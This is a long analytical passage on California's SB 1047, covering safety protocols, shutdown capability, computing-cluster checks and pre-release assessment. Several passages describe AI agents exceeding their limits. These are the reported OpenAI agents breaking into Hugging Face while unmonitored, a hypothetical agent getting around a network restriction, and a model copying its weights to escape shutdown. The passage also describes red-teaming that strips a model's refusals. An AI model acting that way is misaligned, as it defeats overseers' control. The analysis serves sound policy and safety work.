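For a closed model that customers can fine-tune through a web service, a compliant entry on post-training modifications might require a team that had no part in the training to fine-tune a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests, with a computing budget of $100,000. The team would then give the copy a web browser and programming tools, run the company's biology and hacking tests on it, and repeat the exercise whenever the company offered customers a new tool. A general statement such as "We consider the risks of fine-tuning in our evaluations"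 would not be detailed enough.

The right test budget depends on who can modify the model. At $2 per H100-hour, $100,000 buys about 7 × 10^22 operations, which is probably more than most malicious customers would spend on a service that the company monitors. Someone who has downloaded the weights faces no monitoring, and could spend about $42 million on fine-tuning before becoming the developer of a new covered model. Nobody would expect an open-weight developer to run a $42 million test, but it would have had to explain why a much cheaper test was enough.

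An entry on shutdown might name three triggers: the model acts outside its assigned systems and staff cannot stop it by ordinary means; users are getting real help with a listed type of weapon and attempts to fix the problem have failed for 24 hours; or a test during training exceeds a stated limit. The entry would also identify who can order a shutdown at any hour without waiting for the board, and which hospitals or utilities the company would warn. A promise to shut down whenever the company judged it necessary would not describe any conditions.

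### Tests named in advance, or recorded afterwards

Earlier versions of the bill had much more extensive requirements for testing before training. The June 5 text required the protocol to identify "specific tests and test results" that would give reasonable assurance of safety, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The tests had to include modifications by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities. They also had to leave a "reasonable margin for safety", so a model that nearly managed a dangerous task would not automatically pass.

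The committee's June version required specific tests in the protocol. The enrolled text required only a testing procedure before training. The developer would then have had to record the specific tests and results, "as and when reasonably possible", before using or releasing the model. The requirement for replicable detail moved to this record. The enrolled text also dropped the safety margin and the outside experts, though a careful developer might well have kept both.

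Calvin explained that testing can be iterative and that a developer might be unable to specify the tests upfront. This is a good reason not to settle every test before training. A test of a model's hacking skills written in January may be useless by June if the finished model can use software that its writers hadn't considered.

It is a weaker reason for dropping the pass marks. Suppose a company decides before training that it won't release a model that helps more than one in 20 novices complete a key step in making a toxin, and the trained model helps three in 20. Under the June text, the company would already have given the regulator that limit in writing, and would have had to stick to it or openly change it. Under the enrolled text, it could have promised only to run the trial and have a committee review the results. An outsider could have checked that both had happened, but the committee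 could have decided what counted as a bad result after seeing it.

The change also affected what the public could learn. The bill required the developer to keep records good enough for a third party to replicate the safety tests, but not to publish them. Zvi's claim that "We also get to examine and replicate the safety test results" therefore goes further than the text. Auditors would have had access, and the Attorney General could presumably have demanded the records in an investigation. Independent researchers would have had to rely on what the developer chose to release.

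### Following and keeping it

The developer would have had to "ensure" that the protocol "is implemented as written". Unlike many of the other duties, this one was not qualified by "reasonable care", so a company that skipped a promised test for a sensible reason would still have broken the rule unless it had changed the protocol first. This would have given cautious lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible, although the requirement for specific commitments and the quality factor would have discouraged that.

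The developer would have had to make senior personnel responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors complied with the protocol, and for monitoring and reporting on its implementation. This would at least have told investigators whom to question. The bill doesn't specify how senior these people must be or whom they must report to, and it lists no separate penalty for them.

Every year the developer would have had to review the protocol in light of changes in the model's capabilities and in industry best practice, and modify it "if necessary". For example, if a company released a model that could only answer questions and later connected it to laboratory equipment, the review would have had to consider that change even if the model's weights were the same.

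The developer would have had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol, with the date of every revision, for as long as the model was "made available" and for five years afterward. A model on sale from 2025 to 2028 would have required records until 2033, so a court could have established which version applied on the day of an incident. The period has no obvious start or end for a model that a company only uses internally, because such a model is never "made available".

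### Publication and redaction

The developer would have had to "conspicuously" publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and publish it again within 30 days of a material change. The Attorney General would have received the same redacted copy but could have seen the full protocol on request. Before the August amendments, the bill required developers to send the full protocol to the Frontier Model Division, and any changes within 10 business days, but did not entitle the public to see any of it.

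A redaction had to be reasonably necessary to protect one of three things:

- public safety, which would cover test questions that show an attacker which steps in making a pathogen are hardest
- trade secrets, which California's Civil Code defines as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret
- information that is confidential under state or federal law, such as classified material

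Under the bill, developers could not have redacted the protocol simply to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit. But they would not have had to give reasons for their redactions, so readers could not have told which permitted ground a company was relying on. Calvin expected the annual audits to help keep developers honest about redactions. The public could not have obtained the full text through a records request to the state, because the bill exempted protocols held by the Attorney General from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature's stated reason was that the protocols might contain proprietary information or details that could threaten public safety.

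Zvi considers transparency the main thing the bill would have added to existing law, and says the public would have known when companies were training covered models. This is likely true of a developer's first covered model, because the developer would have had to publish its protocol before training. But a company whose protocol covered all its models might have started its next training run without publishing anything new.

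### How company frameworks compare

Several developers already publish similar documents. Anthropic released the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organization GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted one.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, has sections on risk reports, external review, governance, and publication with redactions. A companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for the company's safety work. Anthropic (2026) says it redacts the public roadmap partly to protect sensitive intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. Those reasons match two of the bill's three grounds for redaction. All full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit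 Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, receive the full roadmap, but no state official has a right to see it.

Some of the roadmap's goals are easy to check. Anthropic promised a comprehensive internal report on its data retention policies, and says its leadership received the report on March 29, 2026. But a finished report shows that staff did the work, while SB 1047 would have called for rules specific enough to show whether a particular model had received the required tests and protections. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the new policy. That flexibility would have been hard to reconcile with the bill's demand for objective requirements.

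OpenAI divides the material between two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The bill addresses a risk similar to the last, from models that help build other models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers security, who is responsible for managing risk, and how the framework is updated and approved. OpenAI describes it as a public document focused on specific regulatory obligations. As written, these provisions are close to several of the nine elements. Neither the governance framework nor Anthropic's policy has a section on shutdown, although either company might cover it under another heading.

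In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an evaluation. The company then acknowledged that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If OpenAI had promised monitoring in a protocol under SB 1047, the lapse would have plainly violated it. Otherwise, the Attorney General would have had to argue that a careful developer would have included monitoring in the protocol.

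In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and had made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20 per cent more computing. That would add $28 million to the $140 million run costed earlier if the monitoring covered the whole run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. This was well short of a full shutdown, which would also have stopped every copy of the model that OpenAI controlled.

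Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025, defines levels of dangerous capability and recommends security levels and safeguards for each. It overlaps with much of what the bill required a protocol to include on testing and protection. However, the bill's definition also required a protocol to set conditions for training or operating a model, which the framework's recommendations do not do.

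### What it meant that a company could change its own rules

SB 1047 would have let a developer rewrite its protocol without state approval, just as companies could rewrite their own frameworks. The company that promised four weeks of testing for biological weapons and ran only one would have followed its protocol as written if it had first amended it, using the procedure set out there. It could have made the change on Monday, released the model on Friday and told the public almost a month later.

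A developer that cut a test from its protocol would still have owed reasonable care. The Attorney General could have cited the old version and the date of the change to argue that a careful developer would have kept the test. Good reasons for the change, written down at the time, would have helped the developer considerably.

Such changes are common. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. Some revisions were minor. In April, for example, Anthropic (2026) clarified two passages that readers had queried, which would hardly have counted as a material change. Version 3.0 was a much larger revision that, among other things, weakened the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Zvi says it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest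 about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice.

Under SB 1047, Anthropic could have made the same change and published it within 30 days. GovAI's argument would have been stronger than it is for a voluntary policy, because failing to keep a commitment in a protocol would have been a violation. The bill would have given the people Zvi has in mind no remedy for relying on the old version. A court would have considered only whether the new protocol was good enough.

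A developer's procedure for changing its protocol might also have allowed changes in response to competitors. OpenAI reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The nine elements don't rule out such a clause. But the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk had no exception for competitors' actions, so the clause could have relaxed only the company's own rules.

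SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a comparable framework. According to the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, however, it sets no particular standards and requires a developer to disclose only whether and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about openness in one respect, since a developer must publicly justify each material change and, as far as it safely can, describe and justify its redactions.

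## The shutdown capability and the duties of computing clusters

Besides describing in its protocol when it would carry out a full shutdown, a developer needed the practical means to do it. Before training began, it had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The enrolled text of the California Legislature defines this as stopping all of the following:

- the training of a covered model
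- a covered model that a developer controls
- every covered model derivative that a developer controls

An unmodified copy counts as a derivative, so the third item covers every copy running on the developer's servers, including the fine-tuned versions it hosts for customers. The definition concerns only operation, so a developer could have kept the weights in storage and restarted the model after fixing the problem.

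The bill doesn't define "promptly". A court would probably have asked how quickly a careful developer would need to act, given the danger. An hour may be too long if a model is attacking a power company's network, but acceptable if testers have found a weakness that nobody is exploiting. "Promptly" describes the capability, so a developer that could stop everything in ten minutes would have complied even if it chose to take a day in a particular case.

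The bill would have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which could be a reason to shut down gradually. If an electricity company used a hosted model to balance supply and demand, for example, the developer could have stopped the model's other copies first and given the company an hour to switch to older software. To do that, the developer would have needed to know beforehand which customers ran essential services. The duty to consider disruption would not have excused a developer that lacked the means to shut down.

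### Who decided when to shut down

The bill does not specify any event that compels a full shutdown. The April text required the protocol to describe the conditions that "would require" one, while the enrolled text required it to describe the conditions under which the developer "would enact" one. Under both versions, the developer would have chosen the conditions and been bound by them until it amended the protocol.

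A developer would have had a commercial reason to set narrow conditions for a shutdown. At $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that sits idle for a day wastes $4.8 million of computing, and a company that withdraws its main product also loses sales. A protocol that allowed a shutdown only after a confirmed mass-casualty attack would have met the requirement to state conditions, but it would also have been strong evidence of the protocol's poor quality when a court judged whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

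A separate provision banned the use or release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer that learned of such a risk after release would have had to withdraw the model, though it could have kept testing it. A court might also have ordered a shutdown in a suit by the Attorney General.

### From every copy to the copies a developer controls

| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop |
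|---|---|
| April 16 | The model and all its copies and derivatives, on every computer and storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", including machines provided remotely by agreement |
| June 5 | The same, but only on machines held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licensed copies |
| June 18 (committee amendments) | "Any" of three things: training, the covered model, and derivatives that a developer controls |
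| September 3 (enrolled) | "All" of three things: training, the covered model if a developer controls it, and derivatives that a developer controls |

The phrase "a person" made the April wording ambiguous. If it meant the person carrying out the shutdown, a developer had to be able to stop only its own copies. If it meant anyone, the developer also had to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop. Zvi believed that the narrower meaning had always been the intended one. Shortly before the June 5 amendment, Wiener likewise said that the provision applied only to models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

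The broader meaning would have amounted to a ban on releasing model weights openly. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it on a machine with no internet connection, where the developer's commands can't reach it. A developer could ship the weights with software that checks for a stop signal, or train the model to obey a stop phrase, but a user can delete the software and remove the trained behavior by fine-tuning. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, argued in an open letter that companies have little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it.

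The June 5 text tried to solve this with an exception for access under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. The exception would have covered weights that anyone could download by accepting standard terms, but not weights supplied under a contract negotiated with a bank. It mattered because the text extended to machines held by cluster operators, where many users of open models run their copies. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions unnecessarily difficult to interpret and "altogether insufficient". It still thought developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models, and that this would hinder open release.

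The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped the licence exception in June and limited the duty to derivatives the developer controlled. Its staff explained that developers could now build the capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of into the model itself. They wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

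That answer was sound, because the original developer does not control a downloaded copy. The June definition had a smaller flaw. Stopping "any" of the three things could have counted as a full shutdown, even if a company stopped only its training run and left the released model online. The enrolled text fixed this by requiring "all" three, and it also applied the control limit to the covered model itself.

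The duty became broader in one respect because the limited duty exemption was removed. The enrolled bill required the shutdown capability for every covered model, even if the developer thought the model was harmless.

### What "control" left uncertain

The bill does not define control. A developer clearly controls copies on its own servers and on machines it rents, even though the bill no longer included the April version's reference to remotely provided machines. It would not control stolen weights.

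Two common commercial arrangements are harder. In the first, a cloud company hosts the model on its own machines and sells access to its customers. The developer may be able to switch those copies off, or it may have only a contractual right to ask the cloud company to do so. In the second, a customer such as a bank installs the weights in its own data centre under a confidential licence. The developer could sue if the bank ignored an instruction to stop, but a lawsuit wouldn't shut the model down promptly. If a contractual right counts as control, the developer would have needed a technical way to enforce it. If it doesn't, a developer could have reduced its shutdown duty by giving up the ability to switch off its customers' copies. A court following the instruction to interpret the act liberally might have rejected that result, though the text offers no clear way to avoid it.

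### What a working capability involves

A developer first needs a current list of everything that is running, which can include thousands of copies of a model. Stored at one byte per weight, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a server with eight H100s. A company that uses 40,000 H100s to answer customers' requests could therefore have 5,000 copies running at once. Other copies may be running for internal tools, safety tests and experiments, and staff can easily forget about those.

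Sending a stop command to each copy of the model works only if the command arrives. A safer design gives each server a permission that expires after, say, ten minutes unless a central service renews it. When the company stops renewing permissions, every copy shuts down within ten minutes, including those that have lost contact. But a fault in the central service can take the whole product offline, which could disrupt a hospital or utility that relies on it. The same method could work for copies in another company's cloud if the contract required the host to use it.

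Stopping a training run is easier in most respects. The chips exchange results after every small step, so the run halts if enough of them stop. Hardware failures interrupt large runs anyway, and the developer can resume from the last saved copy of the weights. Losing half an hour of work on 100,000 H100s would cost about $100,000 at $2 per chip-hour, a small fraction of the cost of a $140 million run. But the software that manages a run often restarts it automatically after a failure, so a shutdown has to disable the restart too. During reinforcement learning, the developer may also have to stop many copies of the model running on separate machines.

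Agents are the most difficult case because stopping the model prevents new decisions but doesn't undo what the agent has already started. A payment may be on its way, a database may be half converted to a new format, and a program the agent wrote may keep running on someone else's server. None of these is a covered model or a derivative, so the developer could have completed a "full shutdown" while the damage continued. To limit such damage, a developer can give agents passwords and payment accounts that it can cancel centrally, and keep a log of what they start.

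The definition also does not cover a model's escaped copies, which many people would most want to be able to shut down. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server, the new copy would be a derivative that the developer did not control. The developer could have met the duty in full by stopping everything in its own data centres, even with the escaped copy still running. Protection against such an escape had to come from the cybersecurity duty. A developer would also have been wise to keep the shutdown controls on systems the model could not reach, so that a shutdown never depended on the model complying.

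The bill required the developer to re-evaluate its "capabilities" every year along with its other safeguards. It did not require shutdown drills, but a company probably could not have re-evaluated its shutdown capability properly without ever testing it.

### Which operators counted as computing clusters

Section 22604 would have placed a second set of duties on companies that rent out computing power. It applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", defined as a set of machines that are "transitively" connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, have a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, and can be used to train AI. "Transitively" means that if machine A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even if A and C aren't directly linked.

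The number of chips needed is 10^20 divided by the peak speed of one chip. For an H100 doing 16-bit operations, that is 10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12), or about 101,000 chips. The bill does not specify a precision, and using the H100's faster 8-bit speed halves the number.

| Chip | Chips needed at 16-bit speed | Chips needed at 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

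A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have fallen about 1 per cent short of the threshold if measured by 16-bit operations, but would have easily exceeded it if measured by 8-bit operations. The 8-bit measure fits the words "theoretical maximum" better, because it gives the most the machines could do. By either measure, only the largest cloud companies and a few specialist providers would have qualified in 2024. More would have qualified as chips improved, because the Government Operations Agency could update the compute thresholds for models but not for clusters.

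A customer could have trained a covered model on a cluster below the threshold. A cluster of 40,000 H100s falls short on both counts in the table, yet at 40 per cent utilization it could perform 10^26 operations in about 73 days. The operator would not have had to ask the customer any questions, though the customer would still have had all of a developer's duties.

The section also did not apply to a company that trained its models on its own cluster, because the duties depended on having a customer. It did not cover a supercomputer run by a federal laboratory either, because the laboratory was not a "person" under this section, just as it was not one under the definition of a developer.

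### Checking the customer

The duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, which depends on both the number of chips and how long they run. At 40 per cent utilization, 10,000 H100s rented for a year perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cost $175 million, which is enough. Over the same period, 3,000 H100s perform 3.7 × 10^25 operations and cost $53 million, which is too little to train a covered model from scratch but enough to create one by fine-tuning an existing covered model. A cautious operator would therefore have used the lower threshold for fine-tuning.

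For each such customer, the operator needed written policies and procedures to do the following:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment, down to card numbers or cryptocurrency wallets
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- confirm the information and repeat the assessment before each further use of that much computing
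- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the date and time of each access or administrative action
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly any resources used to train or operate models under the customer's control

Banks have long made similar "know your customer" checks to detect money laundering. To limit the intrusion, the bill allowed operators to ask a company for corporate contact details instead of a named employee's. It also required operators to consider industry best practice and federal guidance.

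The checks would have created records that investigators could later have used to find out who had trained a particular model. The records could also have helped the Attorney General find developers who had wrongly decided that their models were outside the bill. But an operator that concluded that a customer planned to train a covered model would not have had to refuse the business, notify the state or ask whether the customer had a safety protocol.

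A customer could have avoided triggering the duties by splitting its purchases among several operators, so that none sold it enough computing. This would have been inconvenient for a single large training run, because the chips need fast connections to one another. Section 22604 also has no rule for combining purchases by related companies from the same operator.

The April text of the bill would have required operators to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, and to reassess every year. The committee changed "deploy" to "train", which fits the amount of computing involved, and replaced the annual check with one before each use. The new timing was stricter for a customer that rented a large cluster twice in a year. It may have been looser for one with a continuous three-year lease, which could count as a single use.

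### The operator's own switch

An operator's shutdown duty would have applied to any "models under the customer's control", whether or not they were covered models. It could therefore have applied to some open-weight copies that the original developer could not shut down. If a company ran a downloaded model on a rented cluster and used enough computing to trigger section 22604, the cloud operator would have needed to be able to shut it down. The duty would not have applied to someone running the same model on a few machines of their own.

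When a developer trained on rented machines, both the developer and the cluster's operator would have been able to stop the run. The operator's control would be useful if the developer's own controls failed, but it would also give the operator a good deal of power over its customer. The April text had mentioned shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The committee removed those words, and the enrolled text neither specifies when an operator should shut down a customer's run nor requires the operator to state its own conditions for doing so. Only developers had a duty to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, although a cloud company that cut off a large customer could do just as much damage.

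### What SB 53 kept

SB 53 does not require developers to have a shutdown capability or cluster operators to check their customers. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that large developers disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of models that they owned and controlled, but the final law left this rule out. The committee's staff stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the bill would not require developers to have that ability.

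The enacted law omits even this, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A large developer must describe how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but the description need not mention shutdown. If the developer does promise in its framework to shut a model down in certain circumstances, the law requires it to comply.

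## Assessment before use or release, and the ban on unreasonable risk

SB 1047 would have let developers test a trained covered model freely, but required four steps before any other use. Developers would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, record their tests, take reasonable care over safeguards, and take reasonable care to make the model's actions traceable. A separate rule would have banned any use or release that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the assessment concluded.

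### What counted as use

Under the bill the California Legislature passed, a developer would have had to meet these duties before making a model available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". The duties also applied before the developer used the model for any purpose "not exclusively related to" the model's training or reasonable evaluation, or to compliance with state or federal law. A company that used a model only internally could therefore have had to take all four steps.

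The word "exclusively" narrows the exception. If engineers have a new model write code for the company's products and also note how well it does, the evaluation is genuine but isn't the only purpose, so the developer must complete the four steps first. Using the model for research on a successor also requires the four steps, because the exception covers only work on "the covered model" itself.

The bill left a gap during training, because a model became covered only when its training passed 10^26 operations. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations could have let its staff use a copy saved at 9 × 10^25, and on a literal reading, neither the four steps nor the ban would have applied to that copy.

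"Foreseeably public" probably refers to nominally private releases that are likely to leak. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. A developer that repeated this with a covered model could hardly have claimed that public use was unforeseeable. Letting a few outside specialists test a model under contract, on the developer's own servers, would normally still have counted as evaluation.

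### How internal use came into the bill

The duty and the ban did not always cover the same uses.

| Version | When the pre-use duties applied | What the ban covered |
|---|---|---|
| June 5 | Before "commercial, public, or widespread use" | Starting any of those uses |
| June 18 (committee amendments) | Before any use, or before making the model available for commercial or public use | Commercial or public use, or making the model available for it |
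| August 22 and enrolled | Before any use outside training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, or before commercial, public or foreseeably public release | The same uses and releases |

The phrase "widespread use" in the June 5 text of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) might have covered a company that gave a model to 50,000 employees, but hardly a research team of 40.

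The June amendments of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection extended the assessment requirement to all use but left private use out of the ban. They made no exception for testing, so read literally, they required developers to assess a model before running it, which is impossible. The final text solved this problem with an exception for reasonable evaluation.

In the July 3 version of the bill, the ban still covered only commercial or public use, according to the official digest reproduced by Plural Policy, a site that tracks state bills. Foley & Lardner noted that month that the bill did not mention private or non-profit use, and thought its effect on companies with in-house models was unclear. That doubt was fair, because a company that uses a model to write software for sale is arguably using it commercially even if no customer ever uses the model.

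The broader wording appears in the August 22 text, which the California Legislature published a week before the final votes. Legislators added it either that day or in the August 19 amendments. The change made the bill stricter, but Calvin doesn't mention it in his overview of the August amendments, most of which eased the burden on developers.

### The four steps

The developer would have had to assess what the model could do. The bill names no tests, sets no minimum length for the assessment and does not require outside testers, though the developer's own protocol would have had to identify a testing procedure. The bill also does not define "reasonably capable". The phrase presumably excludes far-fetched links to disaster, such as a model having taught high-school chemistry to someone who later became a terrorist, with no other contribution.

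Next, the developer would have had to record the specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. For a language model, that would have meant keeping at least the exact questions, the model version, the tools it could use, the number of attempts, the time limits and the scoring rules. A score of 40 per cent on a hacking test means little unless readers know whether the model had one attempt at each task or 50. The bill gave outsiders no right of access to the model, so they would have needed the developer's cooperation to repeat the procedure.

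Such a file would itself be dangerous, because it would contain the most harmful questions the testers could think of and the model's best answers. The developer would have had to keep it for the same period as the protocol.

The duty to take reasonable care over "appropriate safeguards" would have covered the original model and its derivatives, including those the developer did not control, which the cybersecurity and shutdown duties left out. An open-weight developer would therefore have had to consider copies on other people's machines.

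As the last step, the developer had to take reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible", that people could accurately and reliably trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harms, to that model. If an agent sends a malicious file to a water company, for example, investigators should be able to find out which model sent it. A developer that hosts its own agents can log their every action and route their traffic through addresses it can later identify. An open-weight developer might try a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's output, but users can often remove it by fine-tuning the model or rewriting the text.

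The June 5 text had required attribution to the model "and any user responsible", but the committee removed the reference to users. Under the enrolled text, a company could have met the duty with records showing that its model had carried out an attack, even if they didn't reveal who had asked for it. The change would have made compliance easier and protected users' privacy, but made the records less useful to the police.

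The bill is unclear about how often a developer would have had to repeat the four steps. Connecting a released model to a new tool creates a derivative, and the developer would have had to complete the steps before using a derivative. But the assessment concerns only "the covered model". A developer could reasonably have relied on its original assessment for a minor change, but probably not for one that gave the model a new way to do harm, such as access to laboratory equipment.

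### A biological evaluation, worked through

Suppose a developer has trained a closed model and wants to know whether it could help an untrained person make a pathogen. The developer first fine-tunes a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests, because an attacker might do the same. It then recruits 60 volunteers without laboratory experience and asks each to plan a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the altered copy. Specialists grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Three of the 30 people with only the internet produce a workable plan, compared with nine of the 30 who also have the model.

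The success rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent, but the trial is small. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points, so the true effect could be from almost nothing to 40 points. With 120 people in each group, the margin would be about 10 points. The developer would be unwise to treat the smaller trial as inconclusive and carry on, because the first step is to assess whether the model is "reasonably capable" of materially enabling a harm, and this result suggests that it is.

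The developer now tests the version it plans to sell, which refuses dangerous requests and has a separate filter that blocks suspicious conversations. Ten specialists spend 40 hours each trying to get past these protections, and two succeed. The developer fixes both weaknesses, and a new team finds no others. When the trial is repeated with the protected model, four of 30 volunteers succeed, close to the rate without the model.

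For the second step, the developer records how it removed the refusals and how it recruited and divided the volunteers, along with the task, the grading scheme, every result and the two successful attacks. It should also keep the results from before the fixes, because the final round alone would make the safeguards look stronger than they proved to be.

Finding that the model is capable does not by itself prevent a release, but the developer still has to estimate the remaining risk. Suppose it expects 20 serious attempts at misuse a year and thinks that one in 1,000 would lead to an attack without safeguards. The annual chance of an attack would then be about 2 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent if safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts. These inputs are guesses, and a careful expert might choose numbers ten times higher or lower.

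Even a 0.1 per cent annual risk is high if the attack could start a pandemic. The developer might block advanced virology altogether at first, then open it to laboratories whose identity it has checked. Once it had completed all four steps and had good grounds for thinking the remaining risk reasonable, it could release the model whenever it chose. It could not sensibly have published the weights on the same evidence, because the filter would remain on its own servers.

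Developers already publish much of this material in system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that accompany many new models. A card with a result like the one above would mostly satisfy the first step, provided the company had assessed the bill's critical harms and not only the thresholds in its own framework. It would rarely satisfy the second, because companies sensibly leave dangerous test questions out of public documents, but the internal test files could. A description of safeguards is evidence for the third step, but whether the developer has met it depends on which safeguards are actually in place. Attribution would usually need separate evidence, such as a policy on keeping logs.

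The timing of system cards would also be a problem. Developers normally publish them with the public release, when staff may already have been using the model for weeks. The bill would have required developers to finish the assessment behind a card before that internal use began.

### How the ban differed from the assessment

The assessment covers what the model can do, while the ban depends on how likely harm is. The developer in the biological example could truthfully record that its model was capable of enabling a critical harm and still lawfully release it with good safeguards. A developer could also complete all four steps, conclude that its model was harmless, and break the ban because that conclusion was wrong. Inside Global Tech describes the ban as applying if unreasonable risks "are found", but under the enrolled text it applies if such a risk exists, whether or not anyone has found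 it.

The wording of the ban changed in August. The committee's version applied where there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm, a phrase also used in the July 3 digest. The enrolled text has "will cause or materially enable". The Attorney General might have used "can", which suggests capability, against a developer whose model had a dangerous ability but also strong protections. "Will" makes it much clearer that the protections count. The ban thus came to cover more kinds of use but required a stronger link to actual harm.

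The ban would have continued to apply after release, unlike the four steps, which came before a given use. If a customer discovered how to switch off the filter in the biological example six months after release, the developer would have had to reconsider whether it could keep selling the model.

### Why this was not a licence

No official would have had to approve the assessment, or even see it, before a release. By contrast, a company needs Food and Drug Administration approval before it can sell a new drug in the United States. If the Attorney General had later sued, the developer's own test records would probably have been the main evidence.

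The bill would have given developers mixed incentives about what to write down. A note that a model had helped three testers with a dangerous task would have been useful to the state in a lawsuit. But leaving such results out would have looked bad if employees remembered them, and the rigour of a developer's documentation was a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care.

Some critics nevertheless saw a licensing system in the bill. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection countered in June that it created no "state-sponsored licensing regime" and did not ban models above a certain amount of compute. They were right about the version they reviewed. The critics' worry is still understandable, because a company facing a ban with an undefined standard may hesitate to release anything without official confirmation that the model is acceptable, and the bill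 offered no way to get it.

The committee's amendments came closer to requiring a licence than either the earlier text or the final one. From January 1, 2028, they would have required a developer to obtain a certificate of compliance from a private auditor, accredited by the state's Frontier Model Division, before using or releasing a covered model. An auditor could have held up a release by refusing to sign, much as a licensing agency can. By July 3, an annual audit had replaced the certificate, according to the digest that Plural Policy reproduces, and that audit would not have held up any particular release.

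Other critics thought the bill had ended up too weak. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), founders of the non-profit Transparency Coalition, had admired the original requirement that developers ensure their models could not create critical harm. By August 23 they thought the technology lobby had turned a watchdog into a "lapdog". Their complaint has some force, since the company that stood to profit from a model would have been the first to judge its safety. But it applies less to the pre-use duties than to some other parts of the bill, because the August text had just extended the ban to private use.

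### Agents at work inside the company

The exception for testing could have mattered a great deal in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and in August the company paused some of its reinforcement learning. Even if the models involved were large enough to be covered, these activities might not have triggered the four steps, because one was evaluation and the other was training.

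However, the exception covers only "reasonable" evaluation. The Attorney General could have argued that running agents capable of hacking with nobody watching them was unreasonable, and that OpenAI had therefore used a model before completing the four steps. OpenAI could have replied that a badly supervised test is still a test, and that "reasonable" is there only to stop companies from calling ordinary work an evaluation. Both readings are plausible, but a court might not have needed to choose between them, because OpenAI would also have had a duty, starting before training, to take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks.

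A developer that withdrew a model from internal use would still have had to submit a statement about it to the Attorney General. Suppose that on March 1 a developer gives 500 of its engineers an agent that can work unattended for several days. This counts as use, so the developer must have completed the four steps by then. On March 10 the agent gets around a network restriction, and the developer withdraws it. The first signed statement is still due by March 31, because the 30 days run from first use, so the state would learn of a model that the public had never seen.

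The bill would not necessarily have required the pause, because an agent getting around one restriction does not by itself show an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. But if the agent had access to the company's weights or could reach outside systems, the incident would be serious evidence of risk, and continuing as before could have violated the ban. The developer could have kept running the agent to investigate the incident, since that is evaluation.

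The developer would presumably add monitoring software before returning the agent to the engineers. Combining the model with other software creates a derivative, so on a literal reading of the bill, the four steps would apply again. The developer would have had good reason to reassess the agent anyway.

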